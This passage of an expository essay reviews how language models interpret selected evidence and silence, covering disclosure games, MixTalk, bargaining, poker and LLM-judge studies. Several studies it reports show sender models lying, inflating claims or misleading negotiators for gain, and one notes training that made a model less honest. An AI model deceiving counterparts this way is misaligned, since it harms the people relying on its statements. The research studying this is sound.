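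Suppose jurors initially think guilt and innocence are equally likely, and that a video exists for 30% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones. Half of these videos reach the jury whatever the defendant wants, perhaps because the police find them. Defendants choose whether to show the rest.

| What jurors believe about defendants who have a choice | Chance of innocence if jurors see the video | Chance of innocence if they don't |
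|---|---|---|
| All show the video | 60% | 47% |
| Only innocent defendants show it | 75% | 44% |
| Only guilty defendants show it | 43% | 52% |

An innocent defendant might withhold his video because he fears jurors think only guilty people show such videos. A guilty one might show his because he expects jurors to find it convincing. If jurors believe that only innocent defendants choose to show videos, they will put the chance of innocence at 75% when they see one, but the true figure is 43%. The jurors are wrong even though everyone has reasoned correctly from beliefs a rational person could hold, because those beliefs don't match.

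The equilibrium models of silence rule this out by assuming that receivers know the sender's strategy. Bull and Watson see good reason to doubt that litigants and jurors would coordinate in this way. They judge a rule of evidence by the worst outcome possible among rational people who know that the others are rational. They show that the possible harm from misleading evidence exceeds the possible gain from admitting it if a litigant's private information is strong compared with the face-value signal. In the example, the error is the square of the distance between the jury's estimate and the truth. Admitting the video lowers the average error by 0.003 if every defendant shows it, but raises the error by 0.022 if beliefs are mismatched in the way just described.

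Stronger evidence avoids the problem. If only 3% of guilty defendants had such a video, seeing it would raise the chance of innocence to at least 83%, even if jurors thought only guilty defendants chose to show it. Every defendant with a video would then gain by showing it. Jurors could work this out, take the video at face value and put the chance of innocence at 91%.

Instead of excluding evidence, a court can also try to align the beliefs of jurors and defendants. Telling jurors that defendants show these videos whenever they have one would help if this were true and defendants knew that jurors had heard it. When there is more than one document, Bull and Watson find that a court should sometimes admit them only together. If a litigant can show one document alone, jurors have to guess both what he privately knows and whether he is hiding the other.

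## Language models as receivers in games of persuasion

Companies now use language models to read job applications, insurance claims and sales listings, and applicants, patients and sellers often use language models to write them. A model reading these documents, like a juror or a moviegoer, has to interpret what the sender left out. Most experiments with models measure how much they rely on what a sender says. MixTalk, a game from early 2026, also measures what they infer about information the sender leaves out.

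### How MixTalk works

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents MixTalk, a game for two language models. In some rounds, the sender is selling a used car and knows its true score, from 0 to 4, on each of 12 attributes, or 24 in the large version of the game. The sender gives the buyer a list of claimed scores with a short covering note, and may omit any attributes. The buyer can check a few claims, at a cost, and must then estimate every attribute, including the omitted ones. In other rounds, the players are a job applicant and a recruiter, or a patient and an insurer.

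Claims in MixTalk can be false, unlike the evidence in the disclosure games described earlier. The receiver has tools for checking half of the attributes, such as whether a car's service record is complete, though some tools are unreliable. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender earns nothing for persuasion in that round. Nobody can check the other attributes, such as how reliable the car will be. Every claim, true or false, also reduces the sender's payoff.

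Both players know these rules, and both know which attributes the sender wants the receiver to overestimate and which it wants her to judge correctly. Every receiver has therefore, in effect, been warned about the sender's motive.

The five models were GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Each played sender and receiver against every model, including itself, for 90 rounds per pairing in each version. Newer models have superseded all five.

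### Pessimism about omitted attributes

Mahmud and colleagues measured the receiver's reaction to silence with a score they call pessimism:

pessimism = sum over omitted attributes of weight × (prior mean − receiver's estimate)

The prior mean is the attribute's average score before the sender says anything. The weights reflect how much each attribute matters to the receiver and sum to 1 across all attributes. A receiver who draws a neutral inference from every omission scores zero, and one who lowers her estimates scores above zero.

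| Model | Share it omitted as sender, small version | Share it omitted as sender, large version | Pessimism as receiver, small version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 60% | 0.03 |

The shares weight each attribute by its importance to the sender. In the large version, the pessimism scores of Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini were −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02.

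These scores look small partly because the formula adds up only the omitted attributes, and senders in the small version omitted an average of 28% of attributes. Dividing by that share suggests that receivers lowered their estimate of each omitted attribute by roughly 0.1 points (GPT-4.1-mini) to 0.4 points (Grok) on the scale from 0 to 4. The students in Jin and colleagues' fixed-role group lowered their guesses by about 0.8 points on a scale of the same length, and should have lowered them by about 1.3.

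That calculation applies the formula as written to scores from 0 to 4. If Mahmud and colleagues first rescaled the scores to 0 to 1, as they did when calculating payoffs, the same figures would mean substantial drops of 0.4 to 1.4 points. The large version is better evidence of neutral inference, because senders there omitted well over half of the attributes and the three scores are close to zero on either reading.

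The receiver models seemed to distrust the sender's claims more readily than they drew conclusions from silence. In the small version, their final estimates differed from the sender's claims on attributes carrying 42% to 56% of the total weight, although those claims covered only 72% of that weight on average. This measure counts disagreements of a single point, so it isn't directly comparable with pessimism.

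### Why a score near zero may not be a mistake

The instructions may have produced much of this result. They told receivers to estimate omitted attributes from the prior and any checks they had made, and to "fall back to the prior default" if they had no relevant information. A model that understood unraveling could have treated the omission as relevant information, but one that simply followed the instructions would score about zero. The experiment therefore can't show how such a model would have scored without them.

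Senders also had innocent reasons to leave things out. Because claims had a cost, a sender might omit a good score that wasn't worth disclosing, as in the earlier models of costly disclosure. Senders had no reason to hide a bad score on attributes where they wanted the receiver to be accurate. They were also instructed to offer plausible explanations for omissions, such as privacy or a document that wasn't ready yet. Receivers knew that the covering note might be strategic, but some may have accepted the excuses in it.

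The prior mean is also the wrong benchmark when attributes are related. In the used-car rounds, cars with complete service records tend to be more reliable. If the seller proves that the record is complete but omits reliability, the buyer should raise her estimate of reliability because of the record and lower it because of the omission. If each adjustment is half a point, they cancel out and her pessimism score is zero, even though she reasoned correctly about both.

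Rounding could hide small adjustments too. Receivers had to answer in whole numbers, so one who thought an omission lowered the expected score from 2 to 1.7 would probably still answer 2. The score is also an average, so it would be near zero if a receiver were far too suspicious of some omissions and far too trusting of others.

Mahmud and colleagues don't report the true average of the attributes that senders omitted, so readers can't tell whether the receivers were wrong. They also didn't calculate what a Bayesian receiver would have concluded. They report that Gemini's passive style as a sender made receivers more pessimistic and skeptical, so silence had some effect. Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini omitted the most and earned the least as senders, which could mean that receivers penalized silence. But GPT-4.1-mini never inflated a score, and Gemini's covering notes were unconvincing, so they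 might have earned less anyway.

### When every disclosed score is true

Mahmud and colleagues also ran the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In the disclosure version, the receiver learned the true score of any attribute the sender disclosed. Grok mostly stopped lying and instead revealed only favorable attributes. In the cheap-talk version, claims carried no penalty and the receiver couldn't check them, so Grok lied far more.

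GPT-5-mini became more pessimistic about omitted attributes as the sender's claims became less credible, so it was most pessimistic in the cheap-talk version and least pessimistic in the disclosure version. Theory suggests roughly the opposite. When disclosure has to be truthful, a sender can hide a bad score only by omitting it, as Grok did, whereas a sender who can lie without penalty doesn't need to omit it. GPT-5-mini seems to have become more pessimistic about everything when the sender was unreliable, without adjusting for when silence was most informative.

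The result comes from only one pairing of models, so it may not generalize. GPT-5-mini's estimates were also most accurate in the disclosure version. This is weak evidence that it reasoned well about silence, because the game gave it the right answer for every disclosed attribute.

A cleaner test would put models in the receiver's place in Jin and colleagues' game, where the true average after silence is easy to calculate. None of the experiments with models described here does this. Some newer work on communication games tests models only as senders. Davodi and Gharagozlou (2026), for example, used the classic theory of cheap talk to build a benchmark that tests whether models acting as advisers stay truthful when honesty is against their interests.

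### Whether models allow for a speaker's motives

A receiver who ignores motives has little reason to be suspicious of silence. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether language models take motives into account.

In the first game, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in an image. The second player had a harder image with the same answer. After guessing, the second player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied", and could then revise the guess. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further toward a spied answer than toward advice, as people do. Both models also moved further when the players shared rewards than when they competed.

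Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to influence. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People in the original study moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% of the way toward answers they had spied on.

The second experiment compared models with a Bayesian listener who considers how much the speaker cares about her. The speaker values an outcome at

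λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is 1 for a completely selfless speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. Suppose an investment will either gain or lose the listener $100, and anyone who persuades her to buy it earns $50. A friend with a λ of 0.8 values her buying a bad investment at 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −70, so he won't recommend it. A salesman with a λ of 0.1 values it at 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 50 = 35, so he will. The friend's recommendation is therefore good evidence, but the salesman's is almost worthless.

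Wu and colleagues gave each model recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The recommendations came from sixteen speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four levels of incentive. The model rated how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. The table shows how closely each model's ratings of the options followed those of the Bayesian listener and those of people.

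| Model | Correlation with the Bayesian listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger models without built-in reasoning did best. The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse, especially when they were advising a user instead of deciding for themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14 in the adviser's role. Newer models have superseded all ten, and current reasoning models may not share this weakness.

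A high correlation also doesn't show that a model discounted by the right amount. A model that made only a tenth of the correct adjustment for every speaker would still have a correlation of 1. And because Wu and colleagues calculated the Bayesian answers from each model's own ratings of trust and incentives, a model could score well even if it rated the wrong people as trustworthy, as long as its answers were consistent with its ratings.

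The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues think that the extra material in real advertisements distracts models from the speaker's motives. The design may also explain part of the drop. In the second experiment, each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious, but it received each advertisement separately. Every YouTube channel was also paid, so incentives may have varied less, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

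In all three experiments, the speaker said something and the model decided how much to believe it. A speaker's failure to recommend something can be informative too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Evidence at face value

Models can also look rational in experiments where a credulous receiver would do equally well. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided trial records from London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence. A program revealed the pieces over three rounds to a model playing the court, starting with those that most favored either the prosecution or the defense. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

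Without instructions on how to update their beliefs, the larger models behaved roughly like Bayesians. Their estimates of guilt correlated moderately with estimates calculated by treating each piece of evidence as independent. But that calculation doesn't account for how the evidence was selected. In the first round, the court has seen only the third of the evidence that most favors one side, and a receiver who knew about the ordering should correct for it. By the last round, the court has seen all the evidence, so the receiver no longer has to interpret what is missing.

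*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) suggests that models don't fully correct for a persuader's strategy. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade a range of other models and shifted their opinions substantially in its favor, though the size of the shift varied widely between models. A Bayesian receiver who understood how the sender chose its messages wouldn't expect to move toward the sender on average. Some of the arguments may have been good, however, so the shifts don't prove that the receivers were credulous.

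### Inferring hidden cards from bets

Poker players never have to explain their bets, so their opponents have to infer their hidden cards from how they play. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what cards its opponent might hold in two-player poker, and compared each of its 1,084 answers with two Bayesian calculations. The card-only calculation used just the cards the model could see, so it represents a receiver who draws a neutral inference from the opponent's play. The strategy-aware calculation also accounted for how the opponent had played.

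The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the card-only answers, by 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its beliefs also had serious errors unrelated to strategy. It assigned a 17% probability to the opponent holding a very weak hand, when the Bayesian figure was 66%.

Llama changed its beliefs during play, but the changes were three to six times too large. Their correlation with the correct changes was only about 0.06, so they hardly depended on the strength of the evidence. In MixTalk, an average close to neutral could likewise come from large adjustments that are poorly matched to the evidence and cancel out.

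Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and is now far behind the best models. Newer models play better poker, but *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which compared their play with that of a specialized poker program, found that they still don't seem to consider the range of hands an opponent could hold. For example, before the first shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest, so an observant opponent could infer a lot about its cards.

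A model's internal layers may also contain information that its answers or actions don't reveal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore looks for hidden game information in those layers and also asks the models directly what an opponent is concealing. None of the MixTalk measures would show whether a receiver missed the meaning of an omission or recognized it but failed to use it.

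### Bargaining with someone who knows more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied credulity in bargaining. In their main experiment, models haggled over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each side had a reservation price, the highest the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

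In some games, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and the range of the opponent's. Each model played both roles, with 80 games per condition. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rated how far the uninformed side accepted claims it couldn't verify, from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust).

| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of the gains | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of the gains |
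|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

All five models were mildly credulous, and they faced informed opponents who were often misleading, whose honesty scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4. In one game, a Claude Sonnet seller that could accept $1.29 for rice asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. The Claude and GPT models have newer successors.

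The uninformed side did better in every case, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that uninformed models opened with very demanding offers. In about two thirds of games, their first offer was beyond anything the opponent could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. Informed models made less demanding first offers and conceded more. When GPT-5.2 played without messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half.

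A model can therefore sound credulous and still get a good deal, so neither its conversation nor its profits reliably show what it believes. The credulity ratings also depend on the judge. A second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments on honesty almost identically but gave different absolute scores, and a human checked only 20 games. Nobody could prove a reservation price in this game either, so it offers little evidence about how models interpret a player's choice to withhold proof.

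Training a model to earn more as a buyer didn't make it more skeptical. After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, it got better prices but became less honest. Its credulity score also rose slightly, by 0.11, in games where neither side knew the other's price, and this increase recurred in about ten separate training runs.

### Distrust of honest speakers

Some newer models make the opposite mistake and doubt truthful speakers. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly, and three others must decide where to go. The informed agent was honest in 79 games, but about half of the 237 listeners in those games expressed doubt about its warnings. The rate was 84% for Claude Opus 5, 76% for Claude Fable 5 and 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

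Listeners who expressed doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 5, at 75% compared with 10%. Doubt may not have caused all of these deaths, since an unclear warning could make a listener both more doubtful and more likely to choose badly. Listeners also couldn't know that they were in an honest game. If informed agents often lie, some distrust is sensible even though it hurts listeners when the speaker is honest.

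Distrusting a speaker is also different from noticing what the speaker left out. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models notice omissions. Its agents use software tools to look up records before deciding whether to act. In some cases, a relevant record was missing. In others, it was also missing, but the requester said it had already been checked and was satisfactory. The agents responded more to this claim than to the missing record alone. The experiment measured only the agents' actions, so an agent that acted without the record may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

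## Whether warnings change how language models treat missing evidence

A direct test would give a language model the same selected evidence with and without a warning, and compare both answers with the Bayesian one. The test could use the urn game, where a receiver shown an A picked from ten balls should put the probability of a red urn at 60%, but a credulous receiver puts it at 82%. A reminder to think about the other nine balls gives no new facts to a model that knows the rules, so if the reminder moved its answer from 82% toward 60%, its reasoning would have improved. An answer of 40% would be an overcorrection.

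No published study seems to have tested whether warning language models that evidence was selected changes how they interpret what is missing. Some models' pessimism scores in MixTalk were close to zero, but every receiver knew the sender's motives, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Several other experiments test parts of the question, but in most of them nobody had a motive to leave evidence out, and few have an exact probability to score answers against.

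### A warning that a record is incomplete

Companies often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check a first model's answers. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) ran the experiment closest to the direct test in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They tested whether judges catch answers that rely on an outdated document, using technical standards for the internet, which newer standards sometimes replace. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer standard, but the abstracts left out any sentence that revealed the replacement. In most versions of the experiment, the judge also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this register at random, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as in force.

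The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught, and how many false alarms each judge raised about 48 older standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Caught: no register | Caught: register | Caught: register and warning | False alarms: no register | False alarms: register | False alarms: register and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
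| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Without a warning, the judges mostly took the register's silence as a sign that there was no replacement, although they did much better with only the documents. Changing the register's line from "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" made little difference. When warned that the register was incomplete and might omit replacements, three of the four judges recovered most of the catches they had lost when the register was added. Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, since it had only eight catches to recover. Calling the line an unverified note from an automated tagger had a similar effect on the same three judges.

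The false alarms came back too. Shah and colleagues think the warned judges went back to ignoring the register instead of using it better, because the register was right about the updated standards and the judges flagged them anyway. But a judge can't tell which lines are right, so a warning should make it trust all of them less, by an amount that depends on how many replacements are missing. Suppose a judge is 90% sure from the documents alone that a standard is outdated. If the register omits half of all replacements, its silence should only lower that probability to 82%. If it omits one in a hundred, the probability should fall to 8%. The warning didn't say how many replacements were missing. Ignoring the register was close to correct in this experiment, but it would be a serious mistake with a nearly complete register.

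The experiment can't show whether warnings lead models to draw adverse inferences, because a standard's absence from a register of replacements is never a bad sign. Standards that nobody has replaced are always absent from it. By contrast, a missing inspection report can be a bad sign about a car, since owners of sound cars usually have one to show.

In a follow-up without the warning, Shah and colleagues gave judges the option to report that the register and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated standards, whereas it had caught only one without the option. It had apparently detected many of the conflicts but had no suitable way to report them. The other judges used the option three times at most.

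### When a missing item justifies a "no"

In *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer to every question depends on how complete the evidence is. For example, a model sees a list of paper titles, none of which contains a certain phrase, and must say whether any paper at the conference had that phrase in its title. The answer is no if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but unknown if it is the first 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of only the main track.

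Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with several instructions. The first figure in each cell below is how often the model said "no" when the evidence was incomplete, and the second is how often it said "unknown" when the evidence was complete.

| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
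| Rule, and reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, and default to "unknown" | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, and check your answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Stating the rule raised all three models' overall accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points. Adding an instruction to default to "unknown" made Gemma more accurate, because it was still answering "no" far too often, but made Qwen and Haiku slightly less accurate, because they lost more correct "no" answers than they gained correct "unknown" ones.

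Even the rule helped little when a model didn't recognize that it applied. In some questions, only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. Given the rule, Qwen answered 20% of these correctly, Haiku 28% and Gemma none. When Min and colleagues had the models write down what the question covered and what the evidence covered before answering, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence. A warning that evidence may be incomplete could fail for the same reason, if a model accepts the warning in general but assumes the particular document it is given is complete.

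### Finding what someone left out

Models are poor at detecting omissions even when they have the full original to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. They did far worse than when they had to find insertions, and fewer deletions made the task harder. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap, though people who leave out bad news don't usually mark the gap. The improvement fits the theory that a model's attention mechanism can't attend to text that isn't there.

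The problem matters in medicine, where language models now draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in another 202. An LLM judge read the transcript and scored each note. Fox and colleagues then measured the proportion of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, which would be 0.50 if it were guessing.

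Eight designs of judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in a clinic, none of the designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

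Fox and colleagues think that asking "is anything missing?" fails because it gives the model nothing to check. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one is in the note. Running these as separate steps detected 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt describing the same procedure detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. About a third of the improvement came from the list, and the rest came from judging each fact separately.

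Both methods still missed most omissions, and neither worked when the note restated the missing fact under another heading. Human reviewers may not have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

Unlike these judges, who had the transcript, a buyer reading a car listing has no full account to compare it with. A model acting for the buyer could still check the listing against a list of what a good one should contain. This would reveal a missing inspection report, but the model would still have to interpret the absence. A checklist is also less useful when the sender selects from a larger pool. If a listing has space for three reviews and the seller fills it with glowing ones, every item is present, even if the seller left out many bad reviews.

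### When the contrary evidence is visible

A model that has found unfavorable evidence may still not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges claims with evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting, or not enough evidence. The prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", forbade judges from choosing a side in such cases, and included three examples.

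A panel of three models chose a side 19% of the time on 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer models working alone did so 21% to 48% of the time. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

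Xu then asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two judges gave answers reliable enough to interpret. They classed the evidence as two-sided in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side, compared with under 12% of the cases where choosing a side was right. So these judges could often identify the conflict when asked directly, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. Gemini similarly did not mention the faulty register, but Xu's judges had a suitable verdict available from the start.

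The judges also chose a side at similar rates when the correct verdict was "not enough evidence", so the problem isn't limited to conflicting evidence. Asking the judges to break their decision into parts reduced the error, but partly because it led them to call one-sided evidence conflicting.

Xu's rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable, especially for conflicting claims. Xu did not complete an independent check of the labels. Every judge received the detailed instructions, so the effect of those instructions is unknown.

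### Drawing attention to motives

Wu and colleagues did compare prompts with and without a reminder. In their experiment with real YouTube sponsorships, the reminder was a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. They tested three models, which either answered for themselves or advised a user, and either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

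The reminder raised the correlation with the Bayesian listener in all 12 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. The largest increase, from −0.01 to 0.31, occurred when GPT-4o advised a user without reasoning first. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.28, while Llama 3.3 70B's did not exceed 0.15. Reminders about bias or the general principles of cooperative conversation helped less than one that mentioned intentions and incentives.

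Even at the highest of these correlations, 0.31, the Bayesian answers account for only about a tenth of the variation in the model's ratings. With the reminder, the models followed the Bayesian listener more closely on the shortest quarter of the advertisements than on the longest in most comparisons, so a one-sentence reminder may lose its effect in a long document.

As with the earlier results, a higher correlation doesn't show that the models discounted by the right amount or reasoned about drawbacks the YouTubers left out.

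*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more specific warning. The researchers used language models to write false news claims and invent plausible evidence for them, then asked seven models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The invented evidence raised belief by an average of 93%. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average score rose from 1.9 to 3.9. The researchers then had another model read the evidence first, infer whether its author meant to deceive, and issue a warning. The warnings consistently reduced the shift in belief and made the models evaluate the evidence more cautiously.

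Every claim in the set was false, so a lower score was always better. A warning that made models distrust all evidence would have looked like a success, so the result doesn't show that they can distinguish deceptive evidence from honest evidence. The evidence was also fake, whereas a fact-checker has nothing to refute when a sender selects true evidence. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lying with Truths* that true evidence could still lead models from many families to false conclusions.

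### A placebo for warnings

If a model becomes more careful after a warning, any request to take care might have had the same effect, regardless of what the warning said. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo, and *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) applies the idea to prompts.

Aggarwal asked models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. A model could make a prediction, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Across 12 models, predictions rose from 6.5% of cases when the prompt contained only the question to 54.0% when it also included a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a separate comparison, models made predictions 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with a genuine one and 36.8% with one whose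 figures were all invented, so they were reacting to the panel's appearance rather than its information.

Asking the models to classify the question before acting nearly ended this behavior. They called the questions unknowable 90% of the time, and made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. An equally long request to be diligent reduced the behavior much less, and the models still made predictions almost half the time. Asking for the classification therefore mattered, not just the extra text or the call for care.

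The 0.4% excludes cases in which a model did not call the question unknowable. Even if models had made a prediction in all of them, the overall rate would be only about 10%, far below the rate with the placebo. More seriously, the classification question may have hinted at the right answer. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that offering "unknowable" as an option suppressed the effect by supplying the safe response. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to ask the same preliminary question about answerable problems and see whether models wrongly declined those too. In Aggarwal's main experiment, which had no preliminary question, the 12 models declined none of the 864 answerable problems.

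The same design could test how models treat missing evidence. One group of models would see only the seller's selected reviews, a second would also get a general request to evaluate them carefully, and a third would first have to say which reviews the seller would have wanted to hide. Students in a study by Brenner and colleagues improved after a similar question, but the comparison group got no placebo, such as a general request to be careful.

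### Following an instruction and getting closer to the truth

Language models don't always follow instructions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that graded work after seeing a randomly generated score presented as an earlier grade for it. Shah and colleagues report that the models' scores moved toward the random score, and that telling the models to disregard it did not remove the effect. American judges have similar difficulty getting jurors to disregard a defendant's silence.

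But an instruction can also make answers worse when a model follows it perfectly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali showed this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), using evidence from shared sources. In their task, a hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt includes these figures and how closely reports from the same source depend on each other, so the exact Bayesian answer can be calculated.

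Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source only once. This is good advice if a source's three reports are copies of each other, but it discards evidence if they are independent. Suppose the fact was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and all six reports say it is true. If the reports are independent, the probability that the fact is true is 98%. Counting each source once gives 78%, which is correct only if each source's reports are copies.

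With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer the instruction called for in all 744 test cases, and following it raised each model's average squared error by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna gave that answer in only 165 cases, yet the instruction reduced its error by 0.014. Ranking these models by how often they followed the instruction would therefore reverse their ranking by how much it reduced their error.

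The difference comes from how accurate the models were without the instruction. Opus and Sol were almost exactly right, so the instruction could only make them less accurate. Luna was less accurate than they were, and following a bad rule, even partly, improved its answers. The instruction increased Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies.

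Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest recent models can do this sort of calculation when a prompt supplies every probability, although the study didn't test silence. If they can, models might make few errors for a warning to correct in an urn game with fully stated rules. Ordinary listings and reports would be a harder test, because a model has to consider, without being told to, how often senders have evidence and which items they hide.

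Warnings about silence can fail in the same way as the instruction to count each source once. In the market where only half the sellers have proof, a model that obeyed a prompt to assume the worst about silence would be off by 0.41, one that went halfway would be off by 0.16, and one that ignored the prompt and stayed neutral would be off by 0.09. An experimenter who judged the models only by how far the warning lowered their estimates would rank them in reverse order of accuracy.
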